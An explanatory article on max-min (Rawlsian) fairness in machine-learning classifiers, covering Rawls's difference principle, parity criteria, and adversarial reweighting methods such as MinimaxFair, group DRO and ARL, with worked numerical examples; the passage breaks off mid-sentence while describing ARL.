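# Max-min (Rawlsian) fairness through adversarial learning, and what it costs in accuracy

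## What does max-min fairness ask of a classifier?

Max-min fairness aims to make a classifier, a machine-learning system that sorts people into classes, work as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The name refers to maximising the minimum performance across groups. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), who held that a society should arrange its economic inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. Computer scientists adopted it because a classifier that performs well on average can still perform badly for one sex, race or age group. Many pursue it by training the classifier against an adversary, which gives more weight to the people the classifier gets wrong. How much this reduces accuracy, and whether the reduction is justified, is still disputed.

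### Averages and groups

A binary classifier uses a person's recorded features, such as income and job history, to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether or not they will repay a loan. Most classifiers compute a score and predict yes when it passes a threshold. Training uses a loss, a number for each example that grows as the prediction moves away from the true label. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or average-loss training, adjusts the classifier to minimise the mean loss over all training examples.

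Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples that a classifier gets right, regardless of group. It misleads when one answer is rare. If nine in ten applicants repay, a classifier that approves everybody is 90% accurate. Partly for that reason, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) measures performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the decision threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

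Group-wise evaluation repeats the measurement within each group of people who share a protected attribute, such as sex or race, or a combination of such attributes. Lahoti and colleagues sort the test examples by group, compute an AUC for each, and report the lowest. The average alone is not enough because it weights each group's mean loss by the group's share of the population. If one group makes up 90% of the population and the other 10%, a change that lowers the larger group's mean loss by one unit reduces the overall mean loss as long as the smaller group's rises by less than nine units.

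### Rawls's principle and the rule taken from it

Rawls's theory, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later revised, has two principles. The first gives everyone a claim to the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities are "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". This last condition is the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry illustrates it with four imaginary economies. In economy A, every group earns 10,000. The least advantaged earn 12,000 in B, 30,000 in C and 20,000 in D, while the most advantaged earn 80,000, 150,000 and 500,000 respectively. The difference principle selects C because the least advantaged earn the most there. They would earn only a third as much in A, and the higher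 top incomes in D come partly at the expense of the least advantaged.

Lahoti and colleagues turn this into a criterion for classifiers. Let H be the set of classifiers that a designer could train, S the set of groups, and U_s(h) the expected utility of classifier h for the people in group s. A classifier h* satisfies max-min fairness if

h\* = arg max (over h in H) of min (over s in S) of U_s(h).

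In words: find each classifier's worst group, and choose the classifier whose worst group does best. Utility here goes up when the classifier predicts an example correctly, so any standard performance measure can fill the role. For training, the same authors replace utility with a loss and turn the expression over:

h\* = arg min (over h in H) of max (over s in S) of L_s(h),

where L_s(h) is the mean loss in group s. The two forms are exactly equivalent if utility is accuracy and loss is the error rate, since one is 100% minus the other. Error rates are hard to optimise directly, though, and training usually relies on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. The equivalence is then only approximate. A classifier that gives every correct answer a probability of 51% makes no errors and has a mean cross-entropy of about 0.67. One that gives the correct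 answer 99% in 95 cases and 1% in the other five has a mean of about 0.24. So the group with the largest loss need not be the group with the lowest accuracy, and a training run can protect the wrong one.

The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of utility. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) divides people by protected attribute and true label, so two sexes yield four groups: women who would repay a loan, women who would not, and the same for men. Its "Rawls classifier" minimises the largest of the four error rates. The paper splits by true label because, if few women in the data repaid, a classifier can be accurate for women overall and still refuse most of the women who would have repaid.

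### What the borrowing changes

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) distinguishes the measure in a principle of justice (what people receive) from its rule (how it should be spread among them). Max-min fairness keeps Rawls's rule but replaces his measure.

Rawls measured people's positions by primary goods: rights and liberties, freedom of movement and occupation, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He applied his principles to a society's basic structure, meaning its constitution, economy, legal system and family law, because these institutions shape whole lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls's least advantaged are the lowest income class, such as unskilled workers. A loan classifier distributes correct and incorrect predictions,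 so its worst-off group is whichever group it predicts least well, and that group may be prosperous.

The substitution matters because accuracy weights all mistakes equally, even though some harm people more than others. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, discusses an experiment on mortgage data in which retraining for fairness cut the difference in selection rates between black and other applicants from 17.4% to 1.46%. Approved loans to black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, but the overall false positive rate, which in lending means approving people who will default, also rose by 362%. Buijsman argues that, under the difference principle, the question is whether black applicants ended up better off once the defaults are weighed against the additional good loans. The approval figures and an accuracy score are not enough to answer that. In cancer diagnosis,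 by contrast, he expects missed cases usually to do more harm than false alarms.

Rawls ranked equal liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second, and he applied the difference principle only to what those two leave open. A max-min objective for a classifier has no such ranking, so a hiring system can score well on it without giving everyone a fair chance at the job.

Some critics think the principle should not be applied beyond the basic structure of society. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that researchers use principles written for that structure to justify local decisions, and leaves open whether this can be defended. Buijsman replies that companies are part of society too, and that a society cannot live up to the principles if only its government follows them. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) likewise extends Rawls's ideas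 beyond the institutions he had in mind. Buijsman's reply is a fair answer on scope, but it defends concern for the welfare of the worst-off, so it supports max-min accuracy only where accuracy is a decent proxy for welfare. His medical example meets that condition. He writes that a diagnostic system that is 99% accurate for the well-off and no better than chance for the worst-off would be unacceptable, even if it produced more correct diagnoses in total.

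Decision theorists also use "maximin" for a rule of choice under uncertainty, which is to take the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called that rule and his criterion of equity, the difference principle, "two very different things". The rule suits a chooser who has only one acceptable option. It cannot establish the difference principle over a society with secure liberties and a guaranteed minimum income, because that society would also be tolerable. Rawls relied mainly on reciprocity, the idea that people who cooperate in producing wealth may gain from inequality only in ways that also benefit those with least. That argument has no obvious counterpart in lending or diagnosis, where applicants and patients do not jointly produce the accuracy they receive. The case for max-min fairness in a classifier therefore has to rest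 on how its errors affect people.

### Parity is a different demand

Most early work on fair classification required some rate to be equal across groups, a condition called parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define the three best-known versions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In the lending case, the positive outcome is repayment and the positive decision is approval.

- Demographic parity: both groups have the same approval rate.
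- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, both groups have the same approval rate. In technical terms, their true positive rates are equal.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and people who would default also have the same approval rate in both groups, so that false positive rates are equal as well.

Suppose 60% of one group would repay a loan and 40% of the other would. A perfect classifier approves exactly those people. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because its approval rates are 60% and 40%. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity. They add that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also point out a weakness in equalized odds, which a classifier can satisfy trivially by refusing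 everyone.

Another version of parity, which *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists as "equality of accuracy", requires the classifier to be right equally often in each group. It is the version closest to max-min fairness, because the two can use the same measure and then differ only in what Lundgard calls the rule.

### Three classifiers

Suppose a designer can choose among three classifiers for a population in which one group makes up 90% and the other 10%. Each classifier's name gives its accuracy in the larger group, then in the smaller group.

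| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap | Errors per 1,000 people (larger + smaller group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/75 | 93.0% | 75% | 20 points | 45 + 25 = 70 |
| 88/80 | 87.2% | 80% | 8 points | 108 + 20 = 128 |
| 70/70 | 70.0% | 70% | 0 points | 270 + 30 = 300 |

Average-loss training selects 95/75 when the loss is the error rate. Max-min fairness selects 88/80, because 80 is the highest worst-group accuracy. Strict parity of accuracy allows only 70/70, which is worse for both groups than either alternative and is an example of what philosophers call levelling down.

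The max-min criterion sets no limit on how far the better-served group may be ahead, so it does not treat the 88/80 classifier's eight-point gap as a defect. A classifier with accuracies of 99% and 81% would beat 88/80 on this criterion, despite a gap more than twice as wide. Lahoti and colleagues say that their notion "permits inequalities", and they think that in fields such as healthcare it is often unreasonable to accept lower accuracy for the better-served groups in order to close a gap.

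The last column shows the loss in accuracy. For every thousand people, moving from 95/75 to 88/80 prevents five errors in the smaller group and adds 63 in the larger one. Max-min fairness still ranks 88/80 higher, and would do so even if the larger group's errors rose much further, because it compares only the lowest group accuracy. The numbers are invented, and real trade-offs may be much milder or may not arise at all, but the definition sets no limit on them.

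On its own, the formula also produces ties that its users may not intend. A designer who knew each person's group could take the 88/80 classifier and corrupt some of its answers for the larger group until it scored 80/80. Nobody would gain, but the minimum would still be 80, so the formula ranks the two classifiers equally. The usual remedy is a tie-break called leximin, which Shah and colleagues mention but do not pursue. Leximin ranks classifiers with the same lowest utility by their second-lowest, then their third-lowest, and so on, which puts 88/80 above 80/80.

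A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still violate both equal opportunity and equalized odds. The 70/70 classifier would do so if all its errors in one group were refusals of people who would repay, and all its errors in the other were approvals of people who would default.

### Other things called Rawlsian fairness

Some authors use "Rawlsian" to mean equality between groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for data with missing group labels, defines Rawlsian fairness as minimising the variance of the groups' average utilities. For the three classifiers above, that variance is 100, 16 and 0 squared points, so this definition selects 70/70. A few lines later, the survey describes Rawlsian fairness as maximising the outcomes of the worst-performing group, which selects 88/80. Its list of Rawlsian methods includes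 group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation that minimises the largest group loss, and for which the survey records average and worst-group accuracy.

*RawlsGCN* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same formula for neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, which tend to do worse on nodes with few connections. It also requires the model to minimise its ordinary training loss, a condition the survey's version omits. Kang and colleagues reason that if one keeps helping the worst-off group, eventually no group is worst off and all are in balance. This works if performance can be shifted freely between groups. But if the recorded features carry too little information to get beyond 80% accuracy for the smaller group, the process stops with that group still behind, and lowering the larger group's performance to match helps no one. Minimum variance is therefore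 a parity criterion, even when it is attributed to Rawls, and the term "max-min fairness" is best kept for the aim of raising the lowest group's performance.

A third usage has little to do with either. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes a "Rawlsian fairness" that Joseph and colleagues derived from fair equality of opportunity. In hiring, it requires that an algorithm never favour a weaker applicant over a stronger one. This constrains how individuals are ranked and does not involve groups or raising a minimum.

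## How does an adversary enforce max-min fairness when group labels are available?

Two different techniques are called "adversarial", so the confusion between max-min fairness and parity extends to training methods. Both set a second player against the classifier, and both can use each person's group label during training. An attribute-predicting adversary tries to guess a person's group from what the classifier computes, and the classifier learns to prevent this, which pushes it towards parity. A weighting adversary puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss, which pushes the classifier towards max-min fairness. Surveys sometimes list the two together. For example, Wang and colleagues put ARL, a 2020 method with a weighting adversary that works without group labels, under the same heading as FairGNN, which trains a graph classifier against an adversary that guesses the group.

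### Guessing the group

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models side by side. The predictor estimates a label, such as whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. The adversary receives the predictor's output and tries to work out the person's sex. Let L_P be the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's. At each step the adversary adjusts its own parameters to reduce L_A, while the predictor moves its parameters in the direction opposite to

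∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A.

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so moving against it lowers the loss. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of the first that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that improving the predictions does not make the group easier to guess. The third, scaled by a number α that the designer chooses, raises the adversary's loss.

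The parity criterion that results depends on what the adversary sees:

- If it sees only the predictor's output, training aims at demographic parity.
- If it sees the output and the true label, training aims at equalized odds.
- If it sees the output only for people with one particular true label, such as those who would repay a loan, training aims at equal opportunity.

If even the best possible adversary can't use the predictor's output to improve its guess about the group, the output and group are statistically independent. Every group then has the same rate of positive predictions, which is demographic parity. If the adversary is also given the true label, the predictor's output only has to avoid adding information about the group beyond what the label provides. For example, if more men than women in the data earn over $50,000, the income label alone helps predict sex.

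Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, place the adversary earlier, on the internal features that an encoder network computes from the raw data. Their objective is

min (over encoder, classifier, decoder) max (over adversary) of αL_C + βL_Dec + γL_Adv,

where L_C is the classification loss, L_Dec measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the original data from the features, and L_Adv is the adversary's score. For demographic parity, the score is the adversary's rate of correct guesses in one group, plus its rate in the other, minus one. The paper proves that the best adversary's score is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on those features.

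Suppose a classifier approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. An adversary that guesses A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused is right for 60% of each group, so it scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the gap in approval rates. The best adversary scores at least that much, so driving its score towards zero forces the gap down, even for a classifier that someone else later trains on the same features. Madras and colleagues tested this on health insurance records by freezing the encoder and training ordinary classifiers on its features for ten new tasks. Violations of equalized odds were about 20% smaller on average than for classifiers trained directly on the data.

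Neither objective measures how well the worst-served group does. A predictor that gives everyone the same output defeats the adversary completely, and only the ordinary prediction loss discourages that solution. Zhang and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset of US census records show how far parity and max-min fairness can diverge. Adversarial training brought the predictor close to equalized odds and lowered overall accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. Based on the published counts of right and wrong predictions, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.4% for women and from 82.6% to 82.1% for men, who were already the worse-served group. Among high earners, the error rate stayed near 45% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men, which brought the two rates close together. By the max-min standard, with sex as the group and accuracy as the measure, the predictor got slightly worse.

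### A game over group weights

A weighting adversary controls one weight for each of m groups. The weights q_1, …, q_m cannot be negative and must add up to one, and mathematicians call the set of all such weightings the simplex. Training becomes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

min (over models h) max (over q in the simplex) of q_1 L_1(h) + … + q_m L_m(h),

where L_g(h) is the mean loss of model h in group g.

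For a fixed model, the adversary maximises the weighted average of the group losses by putting all its weight on the group with the largest loss, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 0.4, equal weights give 0.25, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.34, and putting all the weight on the second group gives 0.4. The inner maximum is therefore the largest group loss, and minimising it over models is the minimax form of max-min fairness.

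One source of this game is federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without pooling their data. Standard methods minimise the average loss over all the devices' data, but the people who contribute most may not resemble the model's users. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) instead let an adversary, "nature", choose the worst mixture of the devices' data, while the learner chooses the model that does best against it. They apply the same game to protected groups and call the result "good-intent fairness". *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) uses the game as a benchmark and credits it to Mohri, Sivek and Suresh and to earlier work by Hashimoto and colleagues.

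Mohri and colleagues also prove that collecting more data does not remove the problem with averages. In their example, everyone has the same features. The label is always 1 in one group, and it is 1 half the time in another group of the same size. Minimizing average cross-entropy loss gives label 1 a probability of 75%, which leaves the second group with a loss of 0.84. A probability of 50% lowers the largest group loss to 0.69, the minimum possible, but raises the first group's loss from 0.29 to 0.69.

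The next experiment used the Adult data, with doctorate holders as one group and everyone else as the other. Doctorate holders made up only 413 of the 32,561 training examples. The game raised accuracy for that group from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for the rest from 82.2% to 80.2%.

The game inherits any bias in the labels. Mohri and colleagues give the example of salary data from employers who have consistently underpaid women. A model that predicts those salaries equally well for both sexes has a low worst-group loss, but it reproduces the underpayment.

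### Why the weights move gradually

If the adversary always makes its best move, training may never converge. Consider a model with a single adjustable number θ between 0 and 1, and two groups with losses θ² and (1 − θ)². The max-min solution is θ = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. If the adversary puts all its weight on the first group, training sets θ to 0, and the second group's loss rises to 1. The adversary then moves all its weight to the second group, training sets θ to 1, the first group's loss rises to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Training with equal weights would have reached θ = 0.5 directly.

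Practical methods therefore shift the weights by degrees. A common rule, known as exponential weights, multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Take two groups with weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.1 and 0.4, and a step size of 1:

0.5 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.553 and 0.5 × e^0.4 ≈ 0.746.

Dividing both by their sum, 1.299, gives new weights of about 0.426 and 0.574. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have 95% of the weight after ten rounds. Usually, though, the extra weight makes the next model fit the second group better, and the weights change more slowly as the losses approach each other.

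Mohri and colleagues use an additive rule, which adds η times each group's loss to its weight and then moves the weights to the nearest point of the simplex. In the same example, this gives weights of 0.35 and 0.65. Unlike exponential weighting, the additive rule can reduce a group's weight to exactly zero.

### Training in rounds

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, turn the exponential rule into an algorithm called MinimaxFair. It has two players, a learner and a regulator, and works as follows:

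1. Set each group's weight to its share of the population.
2. The learner trains a model that minimises the weighted sum of group losses.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × that model's loss in the group).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds and keep all T models.
5. For each new case, pick one of the T models at random, with equal chances, and use its prediction.

If the groups do not overlap, every example has equal weight in the first round, so the first model is the one average-loss training would produce. Later rounds need only a standard training routine that accepts example weights. A person's weight is their group's weight divided by the group's size, and someone in several groups gets the sum of these values. A designer can therefore protect women, black people and black women at the same time. Training a separate model for each group would not allow such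 overlaps, and it would require the group label at decision time, which the law may forbid in credit and insurance. MinimaxFair does not need the label after training, although Diana and colleagues included it as a feature in their experiments.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee if losses lie between 0 and 1 and if step 2 always finds the true minimum. After

T = ln m / (2ε²)

rounds, the largest expected group loss is within ε of the lowest value that any model in the class, or any random mixture of them, can achieve. With two groups and ε = 0.05, that takes 139 rounds, and with ε = 0.01 it takes 3,466. Ten groups need only 3.3 times as many rounds as two. The step size behind this bound is √(8 ln m / T), which the paper prints without the square root. The standard bound also assumes equal starting weights. Starting from population shares, as in step 1, replaces ln m with the logarithm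 of one over the smallest share. For two groups, one of which makes up 1% of the population, that is 4.6 instead of 0.7.

The proof rests on two facts. Let v be the lowest achievable value of the largest group loss. In every round, the learner's weighted loss is at most v, because the max-min solution would keep each group's loss at or below v, and the learner does at least as well as that solution under the current weights. The second fact is that exponential weights have low regret. Over the whole run, the weighted losses add up to nearly as much as the total loss of the single group that did worst, and the shortfall per round is at most √(ln m / 2T). Together these give, for every group g,

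(1/T) × [L_g(h_1) + … + L_g(h_T)] ≤ v + √(ln m / 2T).

The left-hand side is the group's average loss over the T models, which equals its expected loss if we pick one of the models at random.

Linear regression satisfies the assumptions exactly, because a computer can find the best weighted fit. When Diana and colleagues predicted crime rates for US communities, the regulator moved weight towards communities where black residents were the largest group and away from those where white residents were. The highest mean squared error of any group fell to just under 0.02, and the overall error rose. The guarantee covers only the training data, and how well it carries over to new people depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

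### Why the result can be a random mixture

The guarantee applies to the mixture of T models, and any one of them may do much worse. Suppose a designer has only two models. The first has error rates of 0% in group A and 40% in group B, and the second has 40% in A and 0% in B. Using either model alone leaves one group with a 40% error rate, but tossing a coin to choose the model for each person gives both groups an expected error rate of 20%.

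Finding a good single model can also be much harder computationally than finding a good mixture. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017), which uses a method similar to MinimaxFair, shows that a method for solving the weighted problem can be used to find a good mixture. Finding a single solution with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general.

Randomness is unnecessary when the loss is convex. A loss is convex if averaging the parameters of several models never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. In the earlier example with θ, choosing at random between θ = 0 and θ = 1 gives each group an expected loss of 0.5, while using the average, θ = 0.5, gives each group a loss of 0.25.

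In lending or hiring, a random mixture can give two applicants with identical records different decisions. A lender could draw one model and apply it to everyone, but the guarantee would hold only on average over possible draws, and in the coin-toss example one group would be left with an error rate of 40%. The timing of the draw also matters when applicants adapt to the classifier, for instance by opening extra credit accounts to raise a score. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) shows that such adaptation can make the learner's problem non-convex even with random mixtures. Drawing one classifier and publishing it before people respond restores convexity, so the game approach works again.

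Recent methods aim for a single deterministic classifier. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), which deals with parity constraints, averages the adversary's weights over the run and trains one last model against that average. This can lower accuracy or mildly violate the constraint. Under max-min fairness, the violation can be larger. In the coin-toss example, the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so the last model would be one of the original two.

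*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a stronger result for a related problem. When an input is common and its better label is clear, the method assigns that label. It divides the remaining inputs into cells and makes the random choice once per cell, so identical applicants always get the same decision. The method needs no further training runs, but it requires that a computer can put the possible inputs in order.

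### Group DRO: one training run

MinimaxFair trains a complete model in every round, which is cheap for linear regression and very expensive for a large neural network. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, fit both players' moves into a single training run. Their algorithm for group DRO repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances, and then an example from that group.
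2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss on the example) and rescale all the weights.
3. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of the example's loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

If the weights again start at 0.5 each and the step size is 1, an example from the second group with a loss of 0.4 changes them to about 0.40 and 0.60. Each update uses only the drawn example, so the step size must be small to keep single examples from changing the weights too much. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches, and the running time differs from ordinary training by less than 5%. They found that an earlier group DRO algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step much like the adversary in the θ example, was unstable in some settings.

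A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance so that small groups count as much as large ones. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They grouped the sentence pairs by correct answer and by whether the second sentence contains a negation. Training on average loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%. Fixed weights lowered it to 64.8%, apparently because the model fitted the rarest group very closely at the expense of the others. Group DRO raised it to 77.7%, though its average accuracy was 81.4%, against 82.8% for average-loss training. The adversary bases its weights on the groups' losses rather than their sizes, which are a poor guide to difficulty.

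If the losses are convex, bounded and do not change too abruptly with the parameters, group DRO's parameters averaged over T steps are guaranteed to come within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the optimum. Halving the remaining error therefore takes four times as many steps. In this bound, from Sagawa and colleagues, the error also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The additive rule of Mohri and colleagues also converges at a rate of 1/√T. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a rate of √(log m / T) for data spread over many machines. Its guarantee covers the model each machine holds, whereas earlier guarantees covered an average that no machine held.

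### Where the guarantees stop

Classification breaks the assumptions even for simple models, because the error rate is not a convex function of a model's parameters and no efficient method minimises it exactly. Diana and colleagues therefore train on log-loss (cross-entropy) and let the regulator respond to log-loss too. With logistic regression, their guarantee then holds for the largest group log-loss, but the group with the largest log-loss may not be the one with the highest error rate. They call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" in these settings.

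The guarantee also fails for neural networks trained with log-loss, because their losses are not convex in the parameters. When losses are convex, there is always a fixed set of weights for which the max-min solution also minimises the weighted loss, and the adversary only has to find those weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points where no such weights exist. The max-min solution has a largest loss of 0.6, but ordinary weighted training reaches a solution with a largest loss of 1.0 whatever the weights. Averaging parameters over the training run also fails, because the average of two good networks can be a bad one. In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues select a network by its validation accuracy, which is sensible but which the theorem does not cover.

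*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) notes that most theoretical guarantees for DRO still apply only to convex problems. Learning even a single artificial neuron is intractable in general if the labels can contain arbitrary errors and the learner must come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss.

A large network can also fit every training example almost perfectly. All the group losses are then close to zero, so the adversary has no difference to act on. Sagawa and colleagues found this on a dataset of celebrity photographs, where average-loss training and group DRO both reached nearly 100% training accuracy in every group and the same 41.1% worst-group accuracy on new photographs. They prevented this close fit by either ending training early or penalising large parameters much more heavily than usual. The groups' training losses then differ again, and the adversary's group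 weights affect what the network learns.

A designer can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the designer tunes. Small groups tend to have higher loss on new data than in training, and the extra term makes the adversary give them more weight from the start. If C is too large, the small groups gain at the expense of the large ones.

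## How does it work when group labels are missing?

Group DRO and MinimaxFair require each person's group label during training, and developers often lack these labels. Lahoti and colleagues note that US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except to test compliance with fair lending rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs. People also withhold such information, and Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who don't disclose their sex for fear of discrimination. They also cite a figure of 14% for the share of teenage Meta users with a complete public profile. Chakrabarti (2023) argues in *SURE* that even complete labels can be too coarse. For example, the US census counts people of European, Middle Eastern and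 North African origin as White, although society may treat them differently.

Without group labels, an adversary can still put weight on individual examples, but its choices need some limit. Chakrabarti points out that if the adversary may pick any set of people, the worst set is everyone the classifier gets wrong. Accuracy on that set is zero for every imperfect classifier, so worst-case accuracy can't be used to choose between them. Methods for missing labels therefore differ mainly in which sets they let the adversary choose.

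### Any set above a minimum size

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, limits the adversary using a minimum group size. They assume that the population is a mixture of unknown groups, each making up at least a share α. Their version of DRO then trains the model against the reweighting of the data that gives the highest loss, within a limit wide enough to cover every such group.

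Suppose α is 0.2. To concentrate on a group that makes up a fifth of the data, the adversary multiplies its members' weights by five and sets all other weights to zero. If the limit allows this for every fifth of the data, the loss under the worst reweighting is at least as high as the loss for the worst group. A model that does well under the worst reweighting must therefore do well for all the groups, even though nobody knows who belongs to them.

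The limit is on the chi-square divergence, which is the average squared distance of the new relative weights from 1. Hashimoto and colleagues set it at (1/α − 1)². They don't need a second model to find the worst weights, because a standard result turns the problem into a single expression:

C × √(mean of [ℓ − η]₊²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1).

Here ℓ is the loss on an example, η is a threshold, and [ ]₊ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the expression over both the model and η. At α = 0.2, C is √33, or about 5.7.

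Examples with a loss below η contribute nothing to the objective, and each of the others contributes the square of its excess over η. With η at 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.3 has no influence on the next update. One with a loss of 0.7 has an excess of 0.2, and one with a loss of 1.5 has an excess of 1.0. The gradient of the squared excess is proportional to the excess, so the third example gets five times the weight of the second in the update. A designer can fix η, train by gradient descent, and repeat for other values of η. For convex losses, a binary search finds the best one.

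Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that outputs a single number. 90% of users sit near −1 and 10% near +1, and each user's loss is their distance from the output. Minimizing average loss gives an output of roughly −1, which leaves the minority with a loss of about 2. The max-min output is 0, and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gets close to this.

The constant, C = 5.7, is larger than the stated aim requires. A value of √5, or about 2.2, would cover every set that makes up a fifth of the data, while 5.7 covers sets down to 1/C², or about 3%. The larger value makes the method cautious, and it fails if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The adversary can then put all its weight on mistakes once they exceed 3% of the data, so a classifier with 5% errors scores as badly as one with 30%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose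 for error rates. The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, and loosest when a group that does well on average contains a small tail of people with very high losses. In that case, DRO focuses on the tail and may neglect the worst-off group.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had another reason to protect small groups. Speech recognisers and similar products are retrained on data from their users, and people tend to stop using a product that works badly for them. Their group then supplies less data, so the next model works worse for that group and more of its members leave.

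"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" models the number of users from a group in the next round as the current number times the share who stay, plus new users. The share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. The paper shows that training to minimize average loss can make an initially fair model unfair, even when the groups begin with equal sizes and equal losses.

In one of their examples, two groups have true values of −1 and +1, and the model outputs a single number for everyone. The loss is the squared distance from the true value, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays for the next round. When the groups are the same size, the best output is 0 and both have a loss of 1. If chance moves the split to 51/49, the best output becomes 0.02 and the losses become 0.96 for the larger group and 1.04 for the smaller. Then 38.3% of the larger group stays, compared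 with 35.3% of the smaller. If equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the larger group makes up 51.1% of users in the next round. Its lead keeps growing, by about a tenth per round at first, until the model fits only that group.

DRO can interrupt this. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the robust loss stays below a certain level in every round, no group's share falls below α. They concede that a developer would find this condition hard to verify, so the evidence that DRO works comes mostly from their experiments.

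The first experiment simulated two groups, with 1,000 newcomers from each per round and users leaving in proportion to the classifier's error rate. Under average-loss training, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with α = 0.2, it stayed at about 80%. Even a 1% minority kept 75% accuracy, although the guarantee doesn't cover groups that small.

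For the second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained text autocomplete models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one model. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while both measures fell slightly for the majority.

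This is suggestive evidence for the feedback loop, but nobody in the study left a service, and the researchers assigned participants dialects they did not necessarily speak. Some of the gain may also have come from the completion of slang, which users seemed in their comments to value more than the completion of common words. The training loss doesn't measure that preference. Hashimoto and colleagues consider DRO unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not be those with a history of disadvantage.

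### An adversary that learns where the errors are

ARL, the method of Lahoti and colleagues, replaces the minimum group size with a limit on what the adversary can describe. It needs no estimate of how small the worst-off group might be (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*). ARL trains two models. The learner, a small neural network, predicts the label from a person's features. The adversary receives the features x and the true label y, and outputs a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. In the published experiments, the adversary is a linear model that adds up weighted features and squeezes the total into that range.

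Training alternates between the two. While the learner stays fixed, the adversary changes its parameters to raise the learner's weighted loss, which pushes f up wherever losses are high. Then the adversary stays fixed and the learner reduces the weighted loss. The weight of example i among n examples is

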